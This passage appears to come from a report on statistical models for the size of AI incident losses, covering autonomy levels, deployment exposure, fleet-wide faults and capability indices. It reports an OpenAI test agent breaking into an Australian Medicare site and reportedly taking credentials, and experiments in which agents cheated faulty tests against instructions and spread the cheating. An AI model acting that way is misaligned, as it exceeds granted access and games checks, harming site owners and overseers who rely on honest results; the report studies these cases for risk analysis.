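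log σ = β0 + γ2·A2 + γ3·A3 + γ4·A4 + γ5·A5

A2 is 1 for an incident at level 2 and 0 otherwise, and A3 to A5 are defined the same way for levels 3 to 5. Each γ compares one level with level 1.

Suppose σ is $1 million at levels 1 to 3, $4 million at level 4 and $8 million at level 5. If every level has the same number of incidents, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of σ gives about $2 million at level 3, which is twice the true value, and about $6 million at level 5, which is a quarter too low.

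The separate coefficients need more data. If 50 exceedances fall evenly across the five levels, each level has ten. With a shape of 0.5, two levels must differ in scale by a factor of about 4.6 before the difference is statistically significant. Combining the levels into two groups of 25 exceedances each lowers that factor to 2.6. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the losses, since otherwise it is easy to pick the split that happens to give the largest difference.

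### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on actual use. It covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code typically runs for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause.

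Running time is a poor measure of autonomy because it also depends on speed. Anthropic offers a mode of Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as fast. A 45-minute run spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in that mode, with the same actions and permissions.

Approvals and interruptions give conflicting impressions of how much autonomy people grant. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. So even if an incident record shows that automatic approval was on, someone may have been watching.

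Among the customers' tool calls, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is probably too high. People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex tasks.

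These figures describe ordinary use, so they can't show whether autonomy makes incidents worse, but they could serve as a baseline for incident rates. If half of all incidents came from the 27% of calls without a person involved, those calls would cause incidents 2.7 times as often as the rest.

Claude also rated the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 and 7.7. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, so the sample contains much less about agents in finance or medicine.

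No other developer appears to have published comparable figures, and outsiders could hardly collect them. A later study by Anthropic drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. But for its customers' own agents, the company cannot reliably link separate tool calls into sessions, see whether someone reviews the output afterwards, or tell whether a trade was real or part of a test.

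The customer can fill some of these gaps. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) measured turn length and human involvement using activity data exported from Claude Code and productivity data from GitHub. An insurer could require customers to keep such data as a condition of cover.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agent was an internal test model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for this and for unauthorised access to other government sites during training and evaluation.

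Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. There it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to personal information or credentials, but Stanciuc reports that the agent took login credentials.

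The agent's permissions and supervision were presumably the same at both sites, so the difference in outcome probably came from the sites' defences. An autonomy level can't account for such differences.

Ezell and colleagues recommend three groups of information for investigating agent incidents: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools. The table lists the fields most relevant to autonomy and what the public accounts of this case contain for each. The last row adds approvals and supervision, which have no separate field in their list, although full logs might reveal them.

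| What the record needs | The Medicare case |
|---|---|
| System prompt and user's request | Research spending on skin medicines |
| Exact model, version and settings | An internal test model |
| Software around the model, including filters | Lacked the usual public safeguards |
| Tools and the actions they allow | At least access to public websites |
| How the agent gained access | Instructions sent through a public page, without a password |
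| Reasoning, actions and responses from tools | A summary of the files it read and wrote |
| Approvals, live monitoring and means of stopping the agent | OpenAI found the breach in a later review |

The AI Incident Database's summary describes the task and the access the agent gained, but not its safeguards or supervision. OpenAI had documented the breach only by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of runs. This late discovery does not prove that nobody could have intervened during the run, so an analyst who chose level 5 because of it would be guessing.

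The permissions in the record should be those the agent had before the incident. OpenAI did not give the agent permission to run commands on a government server. If an analyst recorded that access as a permission, the covariate would contain part of the harm it is supposed to explain. Ezell and colleagues' field for how the agent gained access helps separate the permissions it was given from the access it gained during the incident. Their examples include credentials from the user or developer and accounts that the agent creates itself. This case would add access through a security flaw. A related case at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, where a model used login details embedded in a public map, would add credentials found in public.

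Some logs may be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for investigators and including only the non-sensitive parts in the incident report. When they wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage. If a customer's agent had caused a breach like this one, the logs would have been deleted under a 30-day limit before the review.

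Reporting rules could help. Australia will require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). But Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a rule cannot work if it depends on data that nobody holds. A developer often doesn't know which actions a customer's agent needs approval for, so the rule would have to require the customer to record them.

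### When firms give risky work less autonomy

Autonomy is more closely linked to harm than a benchmark score is, because approvals and permissions limit what a failing agent can damage. Autonomy can differ between two uses of the same model, which makes it harder to record. But this variation also lets an analyst compare incidents involving the same model under different settings, so that the model's ability cannot explain the difference in losses. An insurer can ask about a customer's settings when the policy starts, although the customer may change them during the year.

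The greatest difficulty is that people choose the autonomy level with the possible loss in mind. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work and level 4 ideal for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. If firms follow that advice, closely supervised agents will have larger losses simply because they do the more dangerous jobs.

Suppose autonomy doubles σ for both kinds of work, and ξ is 0.5 throughout. Firms supervise most high-stakes work and let agents do most low-stakes work alone.

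| | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes work | 40 incidents, σ = $8 million | 10 incidents, σ = $16 million |
| Low-stakes work | 10 incidents, σ = $1 million | 40 incidents, σ = $2 million |
| Expected average overshoot | $13.2 million | $9.6 million |

An analyst who ignores the type of work will find that autonomy reduces the average overshoot by 27%. If the split were 36 to 14 instead of 40 to 10, the averages would be $12.1 million and $11.8 million, and autonomy would seem to make almost no difference.

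Differences in safeguards can bias the estimated effect of autonomy in the same way. The TrustX framework calls for stricter controls at higher autonomy levels, so firms that follow it will have their best monitoring on their most autonomous agents, which would hide some of the harm from autonomy. But a careless firm may let an agent do anything and also neglect its backups, which would make autonomy look more harmful than it is. No published study appears to have measured these biases in incident losses.

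The remedy is to record what was at stake in the job. With V for that amount and A equal to 1 for autonomous agents and 0 for supervised ones, the model becomes

log σ = β0 + γ·A + δ·log V

In the example, this would recover the doubling because it compares incidents with similar stakes. V should measure the stakes, not the amount the agent had permission to touch. If an agent pays invoices from an account holding $5 million, the balance describes the stakes, while a $10,000 limit on each payment is a permission. Controlling for that limit would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

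Even a good measure of the stakes would not capture some reasons for granting autonomy, such as the user's skill. A change in settings made for reasons unrelated to risk would give a fairer comparison. Claude Code, for instance, asks the user to approve each action by default. If a vendor turned off such a default for a random half of its customers, the two halves would be doing similar work with similar skill.

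## Does wider deployment make incidents more severe or only more frequent?

Most accident models treat the amount of use as a multiplier on the number of incidents and leave their size alone. If a fleet of cars drives twice as far, the model expects twice as many crashes, each as bad as before. The amount of use is the exposure, E, and it enters the model for the expected yearly number of exceedances, λ, as

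log λ = log E + α0 + α1·z

Here z is anything else that affects the rate per unit of use, such as the software version. The term log E is called an offset because the analyst fixes its coefficient at 1. The analyst can also estimate the coefficient, and a value below 1 would mean that incidents grow more slowly than use. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of self-driving test cars that includes mileage as an ordinary covariate instead of an offset.

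### Crashes per mile

The best-measured case is Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
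| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's injury crashes were also less likely to be serious than those expected of human drivers covering the same distance. The percentages imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, of which three were serious (1.6%), while human drivers would have had about 1,024, of which 58 were serious (5.7%). Part of that gap comes from reporting, because Waymo has to report any alleged injury, which adds minor cases to its total. Three serious crashes are also too few to show whether severity changed as the service grew.

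Crashes did become less frequent per mile. In a worked example from an earlier stage, Waymo gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. At that rate it would have had about 130 by June 2026, but it had about 80. Estimating the coefficient on log E from these two totals would give 0.64 instead of 1. The software and the cars changed over the same period, so the lower coefficient doesn't show that driving more makes each mile safer. The model should represent the changes in software and cars through z.

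The risk per mile also varies by place. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where Waymo drives, but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive, down to areas within each city, but not for the time of day. Analysts also caution that the cars use only urban roads that have been mapped in advance, Quartz (2026) reports. Waymo also changes where it drives when it finds a hazard. In April 2026 it kept its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. Miles driven before and after such a restriction are not quite comparable.

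### When one fault reaches many people

Holding severity constant as deployment grows is reasonable if failures are separate. If each error harms one person, ten times as many users means ten times as many incidents of the same size. But severity grows with deployment when one failure harms many users at once. A faulty update that harms 0.1% of users would harm 1,000 people if there were 1 million users and 10,000 if there were 10 million.

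Expected total harm rises tenfold in both cases, so an insurer that wants only the average yearly loss could use an offset for either. The two cases differ in the tail. Ten thousand separate errors are spread over the year, and their total varies little from one year to the next, whereas there may be no harm for several years until one bad update harms 10,000 people in an afternoon.

For shared faults, deployment scale therefore belongs in the severity model:

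log σ = β0 + β1·log N

N is the number of people or systems that one fault can reach at once. β1 is zero if errors are separate and close to 1 if harm is proportional to N. The number of exceedances can also rise, even if the company makes no more mistakes. For example, if the threshold is 1,000 people harmed, an update that would have harmed 500 people at the old scale is not an exceedance, but it becomes one at the new scale, where it harms 5,000.

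N can be much smaller than the total number of users. If a company gives an update to 1% of users first and waits a week, a fault that appears within days reaches only that 1%. A company that releases updates this way could have smaller shared failures than a competitor that has a tenth as many users but updates them all at once.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody was reported hurt. The OECD monitor logged the event as one incident, *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026). If an editor had made a record for each car, the event would have appeared as at least 100 minor incidents, and wider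 deployment would have seemed to affect only frequency. An analyst has to set a rule for grouping records before determining whether wider deployment makes incidents more severe or only more frequent.

A shared failure can also start outside the AI system. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The 1,500 figure may be the number of stalls rather than cars, since Fortune (2025) put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds.

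Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes the company's explanation that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, so most encounters went well. The failure was in the remote confirmation service, which the whole fleet shared.

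With a bottleneck like this, harm can grow much faster than the fleet. Suppose each moving car asks for help every 30 minutes and staff can answer 20 requests a minute. A fleet of 500 cars sends about 17 requests a minute, so few cars wait long. A fleet of 1,000 sends about 33, so cars stall faster than staff can free them until about 400 are standing still. Doubling the staff along with the fleet would prevent this. The relevant covariate is the number of cars per staff member, which Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing in March.

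Software faults shared by a whole fleet do not always produce one large event, as Waymo's recalls illustrate. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024) covers the smallest recall, and its *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) covers the next. Figures for the later recalls come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

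| Recall | Vehicles | Known events |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Contact with a pickup truck under tow |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and other barriers between 2022 and late 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations for passing stopped school buses, within about seven weeks |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, within about six weeks |

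The number of cars with the same fault grew tenfold, but the number of known events per fault did not. None of the last three faults injured anyone. The cars met the triggering situation at different times, so the shared fault caused separate events. The faults are too different to show a trend. However, a larger fleet should reveal a fault sooner, which limits the total number of events.

Suppose a fault in a company's cars causes one event a week, and the company notices it after ten events and needs two more weeks to fix it. The fault then causes 12 events. With ten times as many cars, it causes ten events a week, so the company notices after one week and the total is 30. If events are grouped by cause, severity has risen by a factor of 2.5 rather than ten. This reasoning fails when the cars also share a trigger, as in the blackout, because nobody has time to learn from the first few cars.

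Many companies build products on the same language model, so a fault in that model could reach all their customers through products with different names. An insurer covering 50 of these companies should set N by the model they share, since writing 50 separate policies would do little to spread the risk of that fault.

### Failures that spread between agents

Agents can also pass failures to each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agent could fail honestly, report the test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the answer the test accepted.

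In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The largest experiment is the most relevant to deployment scale. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings.

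Some of the cheating started without the planted cheater. Of the 256 agents, 191 were free to choose whether to cheat, and 11% of those, about 21 agents, did. Only six agents could see the planted cheater's code, so many of the others presumably started on their own. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, which suggests that seeing honest attempts fail is one reason agents cheat.

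The number of agents mattered very little by itself. When the shared record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and two of 159 did in teams of 256. Cheating spread when agents saw other agents' work, so agents that never exchange anything are, in this respect, like separate users, even if there are a million of them.

Epidemic models help show when contact between agents makes an incident larger. Let m be the average number of further agents that each failing agent causes to fail. If m is below 1, a chain of failures averages 1/(1 − m) agents, which is two when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. These averages are the same for a thousand agents or a million, so wider deployment starts more chains without lengthening them. If m is above 1, some chains grow until no agents are left to affect, and the size of the network then limits the harm. Wider deployment can also raise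 m if agents in larger systems read more of each other's work.

Nobody has estimated m for agents in commercial use, and it can't be estimated from these experiments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the second problem. The experiments also counted cheats on tests rather than losses. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that agents sharing a workspace fail independently, and an insurer could ask whether a customer's agents read one another's output.

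### Choosing a unit of use

Miles are a good measure of deployment for cars because a car can crash at any point while it is moving. Other systems have several possible units, and their counts can grow at very different rates.

| Unit | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | Vehicles | Some roads are far more dangerous than others |
| Users | Harm to the person using a chatbot | One person may ask a question a month, another may run agents all day |
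| Tasks | Agents that act for a firm | A task can be one email or a week of programming |
| Tokens | Systems of one kind from one developer | Longer reasoning adds tokens without adding actions |
| Revenue | Rough comparison when nothing else is available | Prices change, and free use brings in nothing |

The choice of usage unit can decide whether AI appears to be getting safer. Trout and colleagues found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over two years, because incidents doubled each year while usage grew 4.5-fold each year. If they had used a unit that only doubled each year, the rate would not have changed. With a unit that grew tenfold each year, it would have fallen by 96%.

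Tasks are probably the best unit for agents, because each task is a new opportunity to do damage and a firm can count tasks from its own logs. If it can, the firm should also count consequential actions separately, because an agent that reads a thousand files and deletes one has had only one chance to delete the wrong file.

Two rates are also comparable only if their numerators use the same unit and their denominators do too. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national crash rate would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is. An analyst could make the same mistake by comparing incidents per agent with incidents per team of agents.

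### Two attempts to adjust for exposure

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows methods that health agencies use when case reports are late and incomplete. It corrects incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then tries to assign each kind of incident to a phase such as "rapid expansion".

For automated vehicles, the study measured exposure by the mileage that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Between December 2020 and November 2024 it counted 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile drifted down. The study interprets this as a sign that growing deployment, not growing danger, drives the counts. But chance could easily have produced the decline (p = 0.274), and the incidents come from several states while the miles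 come only from California. The mileage reports are also for test driving, so they probably omit much of Waymo's paid service.

California also requires companies to report every collision within ten days, and these reports were used to check the incident database. The monthly series from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, and the phases inferred from each agreed little more often than chance. Dividing the database's news-based counts by accurate mileage would not have fixed this, because the counts were a poor guide to collisions.

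Deepfakes have no usage measure like vehicle mileage, so the study built a substitute from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counted the stars, or bookmarks, on eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every 24 months to account for tools becoming obsolete. The study used this index as an offset in its model and Google searches for "deepfake" as a covariate for media attention. After both adjustments, the risk signal rose in March 2022 and stayed high, whereas raw incident counts surged only in 2023. The result also held with half-lives of six and 12 months.

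A star is a weak measure of use. Someone can bookmark a tool and never run it, and a fraudster may pay for a closed service that has no stars. The study also rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so measured exposure can grow at most tenfold. If use of these tools and incidents had both grown a hundredfold, the risk per use would have stayed the same, but an index that grew only tenfold would make it appear to have risen tenfold.

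The 2025 result depends heavily on the index. Incidents averaged 13.2 a month from February to September, the highest rate in the data, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars had also grown. The study does not establish whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or the index had simply grown faster than the incidents.

The paper concludes that this model and others like it are "inadequate for risk determinations" and recommends that experts make the judgement, using the models as one input. To demonstrate this approach, the team read the vehicle reports and identified when Waymo and Cruise had expanded or withdrawn. The result is encouraging but not a strong test, because the team had already seen the official collision data. In a severity model without a real measure of use, α0 and every trend in λ reflect reporting and deployment together,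 and the resulting error carries into forecasts of large losses.

### What developers publish

Waymo publishes data files with its miles in each city, the identifiers of the crash reports it used, and the comparison rates, so anyone can repeat the calculation. According to the public-health study, no other part of the AI incident record has both mandatory collision reports and a measure of deployment.

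Figures for chatbots and agents are harder to use. Anthropic's studies of its agents, for example, analyse samples of tool calls and coding sessions, which show how customers divide their use but not total use. Companies that report "users" may also count them differently. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts in every monthly total but in only about a quarter of weekly totals.

These figures can still help if each developer keeps its own definition from year to year. A separate α0 for each developer absorbs any constant difference between its unit and everyone else's, so the model can estimate how incidents grow with use at each company. It cannot show which company is safer, because a low α0 could mean that a developer is careful or that it counts users generously.

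## How can one tell which index fits when incidents are few and every index rises?

Training compute, benchmark scores, time horizons and deployment have all risen over the same few years, and people have also let AI systems do more without approval. If losses grew over those years too, a severity model may fit the losses about equally well with any of these as its covariate. Statisticians call this problem collinearity, meaning that the covariates move together too closely for anyone to separate their effects using the data.

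Putting two indices in the same equation does little to show which one fits. If their correlation is r, each coefficient's standard error is 1/√(1 − r²) times as large as it would be with uncorrelated indices. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. At that correlation, the standard errors are 2.6 times as large, and the analyst needs almost seven times as many incidents for the same precision.

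### When two indices part ways

Suppose an analyst fits two severity models, each with a different index. Both indices have risen steadily, and both models imply that log σ grew by 0.3 a year, so the analyst can't choose between them based on fit. Over the next two years, the first index rises half as fast as before and the second rises twice as fast.

| | First index | Second index |
|---|---|---|
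| Growth in log σ per year so far | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Growth in log σ per year from now on | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Rise in σ over two years | 1.35-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Rise in the chance of a very large loss | 1.8-fold | 11-fold |

The chance of a very large loss is proportional to σ^(1/ξ), so with ξ = 0.5 the last row is the square of the row above it. If both indices had kept rising at their old pace, both models would have forecast a 3.3-fold rise in that chance.

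Real indices have changed pace by different amounts. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds faster progress on the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent training did not focus on that setting. The WeirdML data also cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could have missed a speed-up.

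Suppose that models based on the ECI, the time horizon and WeirdML had each implied that log σ grew by 0.3 a year before these changes. At each index's new pace, they would have forecast that the chance of a very large loss would rise 9.5-fold, 5.4-fold and 3.3-fold, respectively, over the next two years. Another change may be under way. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) covers METR's estimate for Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and says the cause of the acceleration is uncertain.

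### Comparing systems on the same date

Incidents from different years say little about which index is right, because every index differs between those years. Incidents from the same month are more useful if they involve systems of different ability. The equation given earlier for attacks with open models can be used with any index:

log σ = β0 + β1·F − β2·L

F is the best model's index value on the date of the incident, and L is how far below F the model involved scores. Since F rises over time, β1 includes the effect of anything else that changed over the years, such as safeguards or reporting habits. β2 is estimated from differences between systems in use at the same time. If β1 is large but β2 is near zero, the index may be little more than a proxy for the date.

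It is hard to tell which index fits because leading models are very similar. Ho and colleagues put the top ten within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the best score was rising by 0.55 a year, so those ten spanned only about four months of progress. If all incidents share one shape parameter, ξ, the standard error of β2 is about √((1 + 2ξ)/n) divided by the standard deviation of L. Suppose a year of progress adds 0.3 to log σ and ξ is 0.5. If the incidents are spread evenly over those four months of progress, barely detecting the effect takes about 8,000 exceedances. If they also involve older, cheaper and open models, so that L has a standard deviation of one year's progress, about 90 are enough.

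Incidents with weak models are especially useful for telling the indexes apart, but comparing them with other incidents can introduce bias. Firms may give cheap models less valuable work, and open models can run without the developer's safeguards. The analyst has to record the stakes and safeguards in each incident to avoid mistaking their effects for those of ability.

Differences between developers can separate two indices directly. For example, Claude models do better on coding than their general score predicts, so a coding index and a general index rank them differently against rivals of the same age. But developers also differ in their safeguards. Giving each developer its own β0 removes any constant difference between them, but leaves only comparisons between models from the same company useful. Some pairs of indices are almost impossible to compare, since only seven systems in Costa's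 audit have both a compute figure and a time horizon.

Differences between domains may be of limited help in identifying which index fits. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.79 for benchmarks in different categories, so replacing a coding score with a mathematics score might change little. However, some pairs had as few as five models in common, and progress over time raises all these correlations. A better check would use only models released within a few months of each other.

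### Errors favour the better-measured index

Random errors in an index usually pull its estimated effect towards zero, because they spread out the index values without changing the losses. In the simplest case,

estimated β1 ≈ true β1 × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true index values among the incidents, and E is the variance of the errors. Comparing systems on the same date reduces V but not E. According to METR's March note on modelling assumptions, the uncertainty in its horizons is often a factor of two in either direction, which implies a standard error of about half a doubling. If the true horizons in the whole record have a standard deviation of three doublings, this error shrinks β1 by about 3%. If the true horizons of systems in use on one date have a standard deviation of half a doubling, it shrinks the effect by half.

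The error can also be much larger for one model than for others. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven. The difference came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

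Because of measurement error, a well-measured index can fit better than the one that causes the harm. Suppose severity depends on how long an agent runs between human checks, but investigators can only estimate this time roughly, so half the variance in their estimates is error. Suppose also that a benchmark score has no effect on severity, but it is measured with almost no error and has a correlation of 0.8 with the true time. The estimates then explain 50% of the variation in the true time, while the benchmark score explains 64% (0.8²).

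If an increase of one standard deviation in the true time doubles σ, then with 50 exceedances the data will typically be about 2.3 times as probable under the benchmark model as under the other model. AIC and BIC will both rank the benchmark model first. But if firms later start checking their agents more often, the benchmark model will not predict any improvement.

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", is one way to correct for the error in the index. The analyst adds noise to the index, sees how much β1 shrinks, and extends that trend back to zero error. Suppose the fitted β1 is 0.30, and it falls to 0.257 with twice the original error variance and to 0.225 with three times. An exponential curve fitted to these values and extended back to zero error gives about 0.35, close to the true value of 0.36 in this example.

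SIMEX requires a good estimate of the original error, and it extrapolates beyond the data. METR used it to correct for noise in the human completion times used to calculate its time horizons. METR judged that about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length. The correction lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

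Errors in the recorded losses cause a different problem. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (2026), a paper on earthquake magnitudes, found in simulations that when a GPD fit ignores errors in the recorded sizes, the estimate of σ includes part of the spread those errors add. This would bias β1 if the errors changed along with the index. For example, losses from recent incidents may be rough early estimates, while older ones are final settlements. Since recent incidents tend to involve more capable systems, the effect of the rougher figures could be attributed to capability. The paper's method estimates the size of the errors together with σ and lets each depend on its own covariate.

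### Converting one index into another

When an index is missing for some systems, it is tempting to calculate it from another. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

In the formula, C is the capability score. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives a horizon of about three hours. By this formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in C, or about 4.5 points on the published ECI scale. That is close to the five points Epoch AI gave as a rule of thumb when it launched the index.

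A constant number of points per doubling of the horizon is probably too simple. At five points per doubling, every tenfold increase takes about 17 points, but Nguyen and Fithian found that the step from three minutes to 30 is easy, so it should take fewer.

Any two measures that rise steadily from one release to the next will be strongly correlated, even if they measure different things, so a close fit doesn't show which index to use either. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the company's scores off a published chart and finds that they explain over 99% of the variation in log horizons. It predicts 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR could not properly test either prediction, because the longest task in its suite at the time took 30 hours and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

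Adding one model changed the results of a regression from February 2026. The forecaster extended the ECI method with four newer benchmarks, regressed log horizons on the resulting scores for eight models, and predicted horizons for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus came out far ahead, largely because of its score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many of the same benchmarks. Including those scores made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro look harder, and Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus. In a severity model, the predicted σ for incidents involving Codex and Opus would have changed even though neither model had any new benchmark scores.

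The choice of scale also affects how closely two indexes match. Costa compared six systems on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With scores converted to log-odds, a one-unit difference on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro, so the two scales looked almost interchangeable. With raw percentages the figure was 1.31, and with logarithms it was 1.98. Costa recommends choosing the systems for such comparisons in advance, so that they cover the full range of scores on the older test and several model families.

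A conversion between indices is more useful for finding the systems it gets wrong. Suppose a group of AI systems has horizons twice as long as their ECI scores predict, and σ doubles with each doubling of the horizon. The horizon model then predicts a σ for their incidents twice as large as the ECI model does. On average, about 25 exceedances involving these systems would make one prediction 20 times as probable as the other, if the rest of both models were correct.

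### Five ways to handle the uncertainty

The following table applies several approaches to the two indices that part ways, again with ξ = 0.5.

| Approach | Rise in σ over two years | Rise in the chance of a very large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep σ at today's level | None | None |
| First index only | 1.35-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Second index only | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| Average the two indices | 2.1-fold | 4.5-fold |
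| Average the two forecasts | No single value | 6.4-fold |
| Average both forecasts and today's level | No single value | 4.6-fold |

Every index should have to beat a stationary baseline, meaning a model with no index. But if σ has been rising, a model fitted to the whole record with a constant σ understates today's risk. For example, if log σ grew by 0.3 a year over four years and incidents arrived steadily, the fitted σ would be near its value at the middle of the record, about 55% of today's level. The model would then put the chance of a very large loss at about 30% of its actual current value. A fairer baseline for a forecast updates σ to today's level and holds it there, as in the first row.

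**Choosing one index in advance** avoids selecting an index that fits best only by chance. If an analyst tests five unrelated covariates that have no effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 23%. But a wrong choice can go unnoticed while the indices rise together.

The analyst can combine the indices into one factor by putting them on a common scale and averaging them. If four indices have independent errors of the same size, their average has a quarter of the error variance of a single index. The average also represents its components well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between single benchmarks and the ECI, though this is partly because the ECI includes those benchmarks. When the indices diverge, however, the average gives one moderate forecast and hides the disagreement. If a system lacks a score on one of the indices, the analyst has to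 estimate that score to compute the average.

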